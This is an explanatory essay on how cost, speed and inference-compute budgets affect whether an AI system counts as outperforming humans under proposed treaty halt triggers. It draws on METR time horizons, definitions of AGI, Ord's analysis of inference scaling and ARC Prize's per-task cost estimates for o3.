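# Cost and speed when judging whether AI outperforms humans

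## What "better than humans" leaves open about cost and time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already match or beat people on many tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Under some proposals for governing AI, the parties to an agreement would stop training new systems once one outperforms humans in most domains. Whether a system has reached that legal threshold can depend on how much the testers spend. An AI system often does better on a hard task when it runs for longer or makes more attempts, and a person does better with more paid hours, so either can come out ahead if the comparison doesn't fix their budgets.

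A generality threshold is a line that AI crosses by matching or beating humans across many domains. It is a halt trigger if crossing it obliges the parties to stop some or all AI training. A bill before the US Congress uses similar wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their summary of the bill does not specify a budget.

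For a halt trigger to work, some official body has to choose the domains, set a human standard in each, test the system and count the passes. The halt begins when the system passes in "most" domains. The budget affects the result because the tester has to stop spending at some point, and the system's score at that point determines whether it passes.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that proposals for such agreements generally rely instead on a training-compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (MIRI, 2026) of a draft treaty sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. An inspector can in principle count those operations, and the total for a training run stays the same however the model is used later. But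 the total is only a rough guide to what the model can do, which is part of the appeal of testing against humans. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a treaty condition should leave no doubt about when the parties have met it, but that conditions that are easy to verify tend to track the real risk less accurately. Finke is discussing conditions for relaxing limits on AI, but a condition for imposing a halt faces the same difficulty.

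Existing definitions of human-level AI do not set limits on cost or time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, collects several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its overview *AGI*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind set out five levels of AGI, with the highest reserved for systems that outperform every skilled human.

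*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed but still leaves limits on cost and time open. It divides human cognition into ten components, each worth 10% of the total score, and gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 57%. One component is speed, which includes reading speed and reaction time, but it does not limit the hours or dollars a system may use on the mathematics or reasoning items.

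Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of a longer essay, argues that people differ too much in ability for any single "human level" to exist. The price of their work also differs, so "human cost" depends on whether the standard is an expert or an average adult.

### Inference compute and three ways to spend it

Developers train a model at great expense and then run it many times. The computation a trained model uses while working on a task is called inference compute, or test-time compute. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Providers commonly charge by the token, so a limit on tokens also limits spending.

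The number of tokens a model is allowed to use varies enormously between evaluations. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical limits of about 64,000 tokens per question for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and about 1 million per problem for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, raised these limits to 5 million and 10 million respectively, and scores on both tests kept improving well past the usual limits.

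The extra tokens can go toward longer reasoning, in which the model writes out more intermediate steps, runs code, reads the results and revises its approach within a single run. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so long runs depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the harness replaced older material with a summary whenever the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens. Each step builds on the one before, so longer reasoning normally takes more time as well as more tokens.

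A model can also use tokens on repeated attempts, submitting an answer and then trying again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run. In half of their runs, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only acknowledged receipt. Resubmission raised scores on all five tests in their main experiment, but the value of feedback varied from test to test. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), quoted in METR's 2026 review of capability metrics, report that AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, had an accuracy close to 0% without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Few people take exams under these conditions, so for a fair comparison an evaluator has to decide how many tries each side gets and whether each is told when it is wrong.

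A third possibility is to run several agents at once. An agent is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. The agents may work on the same problem independently, with the tester keeping one answer, or they may divide the work. Choosing the right answer can be difficult. Brown and colleagues (2024), also quoted in METR's review, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept rising as the number of samples grew ten-thousandfold. But when no automatic check could identify a correct answer, common selection methods such as majority voting levelled off beyond several hundred samples. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over parallel runs helped most on plain question-and-answer tests, and least on tasks where each action changes a software environment and later actions depend on that change.

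Running agents in parallel can shorten a task without making it cheaper. Ten agents that each work for an hour use ten agent-hours of inference, but the wall-clock time (the time from start to finish) is one hour. A single agent working for ten hours may cost about the same and finish nine hours later. Employers face a similar choice between hiring one expert for ten days and ten experts for one day, although some work can't be divided. A rule based on "human cost and speed" therefore has to specify both a sum of money and a deadline.

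### Score curves and an invented example

A score curve shows a system's or a person's score as a function of the money, time or tokens spent. METR writes s_A(x) for the agent's score at expenditure x, and s_H(x) for the human's. Comparing the curves requires a common unit, and dollars are the obvious choice because people do not use tokens. Ideally x includes every cost of the work: wages for the human, inference for the agent, and any experiments either has to run. An ordinary benchmark result is a single point on s_A(x), at whatever budget the tester chose.

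The numbers in the following table are invented. An agent and a human expert attempt the same task, which is scored out of 100. The expert scores 80, and the agent passes if it meets or exceeds that threshold.

| Budget (x) | Agent, s_A(x) | Human expert, s_H(x) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | 30 |
| $1,000 | 60 | 55 |
| $10,000 | 70 | 80 |
| $100,000 | 80 | no figure |

The expert needs $10,000 to reach 80. The agent scores 70 and fails with the same budget, but scores 80 and passes with $100,000. The model is the same in both cases, with no further training; the tester has just spent ten times as much on running it. At the lower budgets in the table, the agent leads by 20 points at $100 and by 5 points at $1,000, so "the human is better" would also be a poor description of these results.

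Each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to the agent's score and 25 to the expert's. If the same pattern holds between the rows, then

s_A(x) = 30 + 10 log₁₀ x and s_H(x) = 25 log₁₀ x − 20.

The agent and the expert both score about 63 when log₁₀ x = 10/3, which is about $2,150. The agent scores higher on smaller budgets, and the expert scores higher on larger ones. METR (2026) calls such a crossing point the expenditure horizon.

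METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* gives a real example of curves crossing in this way. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, every agent tested outperformed the human experts when both had two hours, but with eight hours the experts exceeded the best agent scores. The agents ran on 2024 models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result illustrates the shape of the curves but doesn't show where they cross today.

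A halt trigger would combine verdicts from many domains. A domain with the invented curves counts towards "most" if the tester may spend $100,000 but not if the limit is $10,000, and a few such domains could determine whether the halt begins. The budget may hardly matter in other domains. If the agent's curve flattens early, well above or well below the human standard, any reasonable budget gives the same answer, so a single score is enough. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that an apparent plateau may come from a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of memory. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance.

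### Three positions on the budget

Under the human-budget rule, a domain counts only if the AI matches humans at a comparable cost and speed. The invented agent fails because it scores only 70 with a $10,000 budget, while the expert scores 80 with the same budget. Under the any-budget rule, a domain counts if the AI matches humans with any amount of inference compute. The agent passes because it reaches 80 at $100,000. The remaining position is that evaluators should report scores across a range of budgets instead of reducing them to one verdict. For the invented task, they would publish the whole table, including the expert's lead at $10,000 and the budget at which the agent reaches 80.

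### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long the model takes, though it is easy to mistake for a comparison of speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this widely cited measure with a suite of 170 tasks, and METR keeps the results up to date in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

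For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

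METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions, so GPT-5 may have spent far less than two hours on tasks that take experts two hours. Its 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task.

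The measure covers a narrow range of work for a judgement about "most domains". METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. The human times reflect someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who will usually be slower than a colleague who knows it well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the domain and on whose completion times are used. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

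The definition leaves out cost. METR limits the tokens and time for each run, and staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, but the horizon is measured in human hours. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in minutes for a few dollars, or it might cost more than an engineer's pay for the day.

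## The case for requiring human cost and speed

Most employers have little use for an agent that costs more than an engineer for the same work. Under the human-budget rule, such an agent would not count towards a halt. Most arguments for this rule come from writers with other purposes, such as defining intelligence or predicting the economics of AI, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply to a treaty.

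### What a high score is evidence of

François Chollet, a computer scientist who designs reasoning tests for AI, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, a chess champion's skill at chess is a product of her intelligence, which lies in how little practice and prior knowledge she needs to become good at an unfamiliar game. A developer can give an AI system skill without this efficiency. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run his tests, warns that developers can use unlimited prior knowledge or training data to "buy" levels of skill for a system. The system's score then doesn't show how well it copes with anything new.

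That warning concerns what goes into a system before the test, but the foundation has since applied the same reasoning to search during the test. Each of its ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program can try candidate rules until one fits. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private test puzzles with a brute-force search over hand-made operations. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that brute force could eventually solve the puzzles given unlimited time and resources, but that this "would not represent true intelligence".

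For a halt trigger, a human-cost budget is best defended as a way to make test scores better evidence about untested tasks, since a tester can try only a sample of the tasks in each domain. A system that works out a rule from three examples will probably cope with similar tasks outside the sample. If the system succeeded because the tester paid for a million guesses and could automatically recognise the right one, its score is a poorer guide to tasks where each guess is expensive or nobody can check the answer. A budget set at human cost rules out much of this guessing.

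It is uncertain how much of AI's success depends on search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, estimates that AI systems use between a million and ten million times as much energy per puzzle as a person, and concludes that they succeed by exhaustive search. The energy estimate is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a system that reasons sensibly could also use that much energy if its hardware were very inefficient.

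Chollet's definition has critics too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his theory, grants that efficiency in acquiring skill is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. A treaty can avoid most of this dispute, because its parties care about what a system can do, whether or not that counts as intelligence. But that also weakens the argument for a budget, since a drug or weapon that a program finds by exhaustive search still works.

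If one system passed the human standard in most domains using a single search method, that breadth would itself be good evidence of generality. Chollet's argument is stronger if the testers build a separate search program for each domain, as the 2020 winner did for coloured grids.

Chollet's theory supports limiting resources of some kind, but it also leaves open which ones, so limiting dollars and hours needs a separate argument. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". It lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that an efficiency measure might include, but uses the number of actions a test-taker needs to solve an unfamiliar game as a stand-in for them all. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count as actions, so a system could spend thousands of dollars thinking between moves and still match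 a person's efficiency on this measure. For the earlier ARC-AGI-2 test, ARC Prize started with cost instead, as the measure most directly comparable between humans and AI.

### How many workers a budget buys

That separate argument starts from impact. Suppose an AI system really can do a job as well as an expert. Its effect on an industry or a field of research still depends on how much of the work it does, and that depends on the price. If B is a yearly budget, h is the number of hours in a person's working year, and c is the cost of getting as much work from the AI as a person does in an hour, the budget buys

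N = B / (h × c)

worker-equivalents. Take a budget of $1 billion and a working year of 2,000 hours. At $100 an hour, each worker-equivalent costs $200,000 a year, so the budget buys 5,000. At $1 an hour, each costs $2,000, and the same budget buys 500,000. At $10,000 an hour it buys only 50.

The quality of the work and the verdict under the any-budget rule are the same in all three cases, but the consequences differ. If human experts also charge $100 an hour, the 5,000 worker-equivalents are no more than the buyer could have hired, assuming enough experts are available. For the same money, the 500,000 would be a workforce a hundred times larger, and the 50 would hardly be noticeable. Someone who wants a halt to begin when AI can replace human labour on a large scale has good reason to include the price.

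The cost c is the price of a given amount of work, which can differ greatly from the price of running the agent for an hour. If an agent costs $20 an hour to run and does 20 hours of human work in that hour, c is $1. Failures and supervision raise c. If half of the agent's attempts fail but still have to be paid for, each success costs twice as much. If every attempt succeeds but a $100-an-hour expert spends ten minutes checking each human-hour of work, the checking adds nearly $17. That raises c from $1 to almost $18, and the budget buys about 28,000 worker-equivalents instead of 500,000. A comparison that uses only the price of tokens can therefore greatly overstate the number of workers.

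The supply of chips also limits how many agents can run, whatever the budget. Even with enough chips, 500,000 agents wouldn't necessarily do a hundred times as much research as 5,000. Some experiments take months no matter how many researchers there are, and some problems can't be divided into parts.

Some definitions of AGI already use economic impact. METR's overview mentions two such standards, $100 billion in profit and 10% growth in world GDP. A profit standard implicitly limits cost, because a system can't make a profit if it costs more to run than its customers will pay. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions in economic value. The human-budget rule avoids this problem because it requires a system to match people across many domains, however profitable the system is.

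### Expensive first systems

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if the first human-level systems are expensive to run. Under the earlier pattern of development, most of the expense went into training and the finished model was cheap to use, so the first human-level systems would have cost much less than human labour. Their owners could have put them to work immediately, used the large profits to rent more chips and run more copies, and repeated the process.

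If developers instead reach human level by using more inference compute on each task, every tenfold increase in inference may raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times, according to Ord. He expects this to "blunt the immediate impact" of human-level AI, and thinks such systems may even cost more than equivalent human workers at first.

Counting the available chips leads to the same conclusion. When a developer finishes training a frontier model, it can use the training chips to run copies of that model. Ord cites Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic, who estimates "millions" of copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many, so a million copies would become 10,000. In the worker-equivalent formula, a hundredfold rise in c likewise divides N by 100.

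Ord recognises that "human level" is an awkward idea when AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. He suggests asking whether the first systems to outperform humans at a particular job will cost more or less than the wages for that job. A tester applying the human-budget rule would ask much the same question in each domain. The answer probably varies, because extra inference helps most with tasks that take people a long time and tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming problems. The choice of budget is likely to matter most in those domains.

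If human-level systems are expensive at first, researchers could use that period to study them for safety, and governments could see demonstrations of them before they transformed society. A supporter of the human-budget rule can conclude that a halt need not begin as soon as some costly system passes. But the same facts support an early halt, which would take effect while there was still time to prepare and would not in itself stop anyone from studying existing systems.

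The length of the period is crucial. Falling prices or further training could end it. Ord describes a method in which a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, then trains a new model to produce similar answers directly. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero improved through many rounds of this process, with search as the extra inference. Without search, each new version played better than the previous version had without it, though not quite as well as the previous version had with it. A costly human-level system could help train a cheaper successor in the same way. A halt under the any-budget rule would forbid that training, but it could go ahead under the human-budget rule because the costly system would not have triggered the halt.

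Ord's prediction of a blunted impact also depends on developers using most of the growth in computation to run finished models. If they use inference mainly during training, he thinks the effects are less clear and could range from a return to the older pattern to AI systems that repeatedly improve their successors.

### Equal cost, equal time and many copies

People often conflate three conditions under the phrase "human cost and speed". Suppose a lawyer takes 40 hours to write an analysis and charges $4,000. An AI system meets an equal-cost condition if it produces an equally good analysis for $4,000 or less, even if it takes six months. It meets an equal-time condition if it produces one within 40 hours, even if that costs $400,000. The third condition is that the system be cheap enough to run in large numbers.

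A system that takes 40 hours and costs $4,000 meets the conditions on cost and time, but a client with a fixed budget gets no more analyses from it than from lawyers. The same budget would buy a hundred times as many only if the price fell to $40. At equal cost, an employer is indifferent between the AI and a person. The larger effects in the worker-equivalent calculation come from AI that costs far less than human wages.

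Speed can matter independently of cost. An analysis that arrives after a court's deadline is worthless even if it was cheap, and a defender against a cyberattack may have only minutes to respond. For a literature review with no deadline, a slow, cheap system may be fine. An agreement that requires only "human speed" could exclude such a system even if companies were already using thousands of copies of it.

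### Definitions that include cost or speed

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when they expect machines to reach human level. Katja Grace's original survey drew replies from 352 researchers, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. It defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is stricter than the human-budget rule because machines must cost less than people and must succeed at every task, but it sets no time limit.

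Hendrycks and colleagues include a cost condition in their definition of "Replacement AI", a system that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, "more effectively and affordably", so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. Their definition of AGI has no cost condition because they mean it to describe cognitive ability and leave economic measurement to other work.

The speed component of their AGI score consists of ten simple abilities worth 1% each, including writing, basic arithmetic and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for speed but 10 out of 10 for mathematics, even though it often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. A system that scored zero for speed could still reach 90% overall, but the 100% that marks AGI in this framework requires human speed on the simple tasks.

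Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) contains a more practical cost condition. This safety policy sets out capability levels at which the company assesses its models for severe risks and applies safeguards. A model reaches the level for automating AI research when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The word "all-inclusive" is important because the price of inference can be a small part of the total, as the example of the $100-an-hour checker shows. Google does not list the costs it would include or give a time limit. At this level, it recommends exceptional security to prevent theft of the model, but does not require a halt to training.

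*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, sets thresholds for the compute, number of copies and speed of a superhuman coder. The company that owns the system must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Even if every human engineer were as fast as the best one, the agents would do 30 × 30 = 900 times as much coding as the whole human staff. A system that meets these thresholds uses little enough compute and works fast enough to change the pace of AI research.

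Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines AGI using a time limit that applies only to people. Ngo, an AI researcher, calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI would outperform experts who had an hour for an exam or a short article, and a one-month AGI would outperform those who had a month for a large software project. In a reply to a reader, Ngo confirms that the AI may take any amount of time. A system could therefore qualify as a t-AGI while being slower and more expensive than the experts.

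Ngo deliberately leaves aside how much inference compute the AI gets, though he suggests that the best measure would be the fraction of the world's compute it needs. He expected that an AI able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible fraction. Even that fraction could cost far more than an expert's wages. The measure is more useful for estimating how many copies can run at once. If one run needs a ten-thousandth of the world's compute, at most 10,000 can happen at the same time, however much money is available.

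Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition requires AI systems to rival or surpass the human brain in "complexity and speed", according to METR's overview. It leaves open whether speed means the pace of thinking or the time taken to finish a piece of work. These can differ greatly, since a system that thinks quickly may also make many false starts.

| Definition | Cost | Time | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
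| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Lower than human workers | No limit | Not specified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Replacement AI | More affordable than human labour | No limit | Not specified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | No limit | Speed on simple tasks, 10% of the score | Not specified |
| Google, automation of AI research | Approximately comparable, all-inclusive | No limit | Not specified |
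| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | 5% of the company's compute for all copies | 30 times as fast as the best engineer | 30 for each human engineer |
| Ngo, t-AGI | No limit | Limit on the human experts only | Not specified |
| Gubrud, AGI | No limit | Speed of the human brain | Not specified |

Definitions that deal with replacing workers or automating research include the cost conditions, while definitions of cognitive ability tend to omit them. A halt trigger based on "most cognitive domains" takes its wording from the definitions of cognitive ability, so negotiators who wanted a human-budget rule would have to add the cost and time limits themselves.

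### When one result is enough

The main objection to the human-budget rule is that an attacker may need a dangerous result only once. Suppose a human team could find a way into a country's power grid for $1 million, and an AI system could do it for $100 million. The system would fail the human-budget rule because it costs a hundred times as much as the team. A hostile government might pay anyway, and it would not care how many worker-equivalents it could buy for a year.

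Ord's essay supports this objection as well as the rule. He points out that users can direct inference at particular tasks, so someone might use 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important ones and suddenly get results at the level of a new tier of model. He adds that many techniques stop improving before they can use that much computation, but that developers were quickly finding ways to use more.

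Supporters of the rule can reply that an agreement should address such dangers through separate thresholds rather than a generality threshold. Google's levels follow this approach. They include a comparison with human costs for the automation of AI research, but not for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test for those weapons is whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and say that such systems may arrive before or after it.

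A further reply is that, where willing experts are available, an AI that only matches people at a much higher price gives a rich buyer little that was not already for sale. The hostile government in the example could have hired the human team and saved $99 million. This is reasonable, but some experts can refuse to build a weapon, or can report the request to the police. Experts may also be too slow, and with a large enough budget the AI may do better than any team.

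Separate thresholds are the stronger reply, provided that the agreement contains them. If "most domains" is the only trigger, the human-budget rule does not cover one-off dangers. AI research is a harder case because a single expensive discovery could make later systems much cheaper, and this is the area where Google accepts a cost condition. Its framework partly compensates with another level that has no cost condition, but a model reaches that level only after its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates.

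Google also says its evaluations generally have to be conservative, because other actors may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into testing them. It treats AI research differently because it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder there than it does itself, and it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. An official body testing for a halt could not safely assume the same of a government seeking one weapon, which could spend far more than a test capped at human cost would allow.

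## How the ARC Prize reports cost per task

A body that tested for a halt under the human-budget rule would have to estimate the cost of every run of an AI system. ARC Prize has done this publicly since December 2024, when it began requiring a cost with every result. It has also published what it paid people to attempt the same tests. In one case it recorded, the estimated cost of a single run rose about tenfold and later fell again, long after the run was over.

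### Tasks, scores and the $10,000 limit

Each ARC-AGI-1 task begins with a few solved examples, the pairs of coloured grids described earlier. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. For example, the rule might be to colour the largest shape red and delete the others. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours, and the tasks require only basic ideas about objects and geometry. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules with several steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on the average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on the average ARC-AGI-2 task.

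ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" tasks, which it does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers. There are 100 of these for ARC-AGI-1 and 120 for ARC-AGI-2. The cost per task is the total price of the run divided by the number of tasks, and the leaderboard plots scores against that cost. Many models have settings that control how long they reason before answering. Each line on the chart joins one model's results at different settings, giving a rough curve from a handful of points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that these lines typically flatten as the model reasons for longer.

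The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run on the whole test, an average of $100 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and about $83 on ARC-AGI-2. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize offered to reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost of reproducing a new high score, and left entrants to pay the rest as an incentive to make their code cheaper to run. ARC Prize's testing policy does not limit spending on training the models beforehand.

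Entries to the foundation's annual competition have a far smaller budget, $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. They run on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best 2025 entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. Nobody won the Grand Prize, which required a score of at least 85% at a cost ARC Prize described as roughly $2.50 per task.

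ARC Prize calculates the cost of a commercial model by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the developer's public price, usually quoted per million tokens. It does not consider the developer's own costs or profit margin. If a model has no public price, ARC Prize uses the price of a similar model and marks the estimate as provisional. It has used the prices of OpenAI's o1-pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in this way, according to the leaderboard's footnotes.

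### The o3-preview runs of December 2024

The best-known provisional estimate is for o3-preview, an early version of a then-unreleased OpenAI reasoning model. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks with two amounts of inference compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six samples (separate attempts) per task. This run was within the $10,000 limit and ranked first on the public leaderboard. With 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times the compute, the model scored 87.5%.

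Both results came from the same model on the same tasks, so they are good evidence that extra inference compute raised its score. They also show how steeply the price can rise near the top of a test. At the price ARC Prize now uses, the smaller run cost $2,680 and the larger one cost $456,000, an average of $4,560 per task. The larger run scored only 11.8 points higher, equivalent to about 12 more tasks out of 100, so the extra spending comes to about $38,000 for each additional task solved.

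The larger run took 13.8 minutes per task and the smaller one 1.3 minutes. The larger run used 172 times as much compute but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many attempts ran in parallel. Even the smaller run was slower than a person, who needs about 30 seconds for an average task.

ARC Prize first estimated that the larger run cost about $3,000 per task. In March 2025, it switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and the estimate rose to around $30,000, BusinessGhana reported. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told the news site TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer match because of how much inference compute it used. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the price of a later model, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens.

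| Source of the estimate | 75.7% run, per task | 87.5% run, per task |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, December 2024 | Within the limit of $100 | About $3,000 |
| ARC Prize, March 2025, at o1-pro's price | About $200 | About $30,000 |
| *ARC-AGI-2*, May 2025 | $200 | $20,000 |
| ARC Prize, December 2025, at o3-pro's price | About $27 | $4,560 |

Most of the conflict between these figures comes from different prices per token. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion. At about $600 per million tokens, they would cost roughly $200 and $34,000 per task, which fits the March estimates. At $80 per million, they would cost $27 and $4,560. The $20,000 given in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on its second test, is harder to explain, because if the smaller run cost $200 per task, a run with 172 times the compute should have cost about $34,400.

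ARC Prize's own page still mixes two of the prices. Its table lists the six-sample run on 400 public tasks, which used 111 million tokens, at $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens. The other three rows work out to $80 per million, so someone probably missed this row when updating the rest. At $80 per million, the run would have cost about $8,900, or $22 per task instead of the $167 listed.

The price changes also affected whether the 75.7% run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. At o1-pro's price, it would have cost about $20,000. ARC Prize kept o3 on the leaderboard but marked it "preview", its label for unofficial results, until OpenAI published a price. Under the price adopted in December 2025, the run is back within the limit. The 87.5% run was far over the limit at every price, since its 5.7 billion tokens would cost less than $10,000 only at a price below about $1.75 per million.

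A halt trigger with a spending limit would face the same problem. The number of tokens in the six-sample run stayed the same, but its estimated cost crossed the limit and then crossed back. A treaty body would often be testing unreleased models, which have no public price, so it would have to decide in advance how to choose a substitute price. Even a public price is only a loose guide to compute, because a developer can change its profit margin or offer a discount without changing how much compute the model uses.

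### The released o3 and the cost of hard tasks

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 1.9% at $1.22 per task and 2.9% at $2.52.

The smaller inference budget may not account for the whole drop, because the model also changed. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and had less inference compute available than the preview had used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but said it did not train the released model directly on ARC data. The comparison still shows that a developer can have a system that passes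 a test months before anyone else can buy one that does as well, so a halt trigger that applied only to released products would have missed the preview.

An average cost can hide large differences between tasks. ARC Prize found that the released version of o3 was more likely to be right when it answered quickly, and that its wrong answers tended to use more tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system spends $5 on each of 90 easy tasks and $225 on each of 10 hard ones, for an average of $27. If a person charges $5 per task, the system matches the human price on the easy tasks and costs 45 times as much on the hard ones. A rule that compares averages would fail the system on cost for the whole test.

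Models sometimes return no answer on hard tasks. At the high reasoning setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. The unanswered tasks tended to be ones the model was also less likely to solve with less compute, so 82% would greatly overstate its accuracy. Counting every missing answer as wrong, as the leaderboard normally does, would give about 30%, well below its score at the medium setting. ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard. An official test would need a rule for such runs, because a timeout may reflect unreliable servers rather than the model's limits.

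### What people were paid

ARC Prize also publishes human costs, but they are rougher than its figures for machines. It says people will solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks for about $5 each, based on its experience of paying them, but gives no breakdown. Two people attempted the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task.

The human study for ARC-AGI-2 was much larger, testing more than 400 members of the public with no training for the test. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and ARC Prize (2025) kept only the calibrated tasks that at least two people had solved within two tries. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reports that the panel averaged 60% at a cost of $17 per task. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the tasks therefore applies to the group as a whole. A typical participant failed many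 of them, so "human level" could mean either 60% or 100%.

These payments are too high to be wages for time spent solving puzzles. At 30 seconds per task, $5 is $600 an hour, and $17 for 300 seconds is just over $200 an hour. The human tests for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's third test, which consists of simple video games, help explain why. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they completed, so most of their pay was for attending.

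The fees leave out other costs, such as recruiting participants, renting the centre and employing staff. They also leave out the cost of raising and educating a person, just as the leaderboard leaves out the cost of training a model. An employer with a steady supply of such tasks could probably get them done for much less than $5 or $17 each. The published figures are therefore a generous budget for humans, and an AI system that costs more per task would also fail a stricter comparison.

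The payment for each attempt also differs from the cost of a correct answer. If the $17 bought one attempt with a 60% chance of success, each solved task cost about $28. The released o3 cost $2.52 per task but scored only 2.9%, so each task it solved cost about $87. People therefore cost less per correct answer, even though o3 would appear cheaper on the leaderboard's cost axis.

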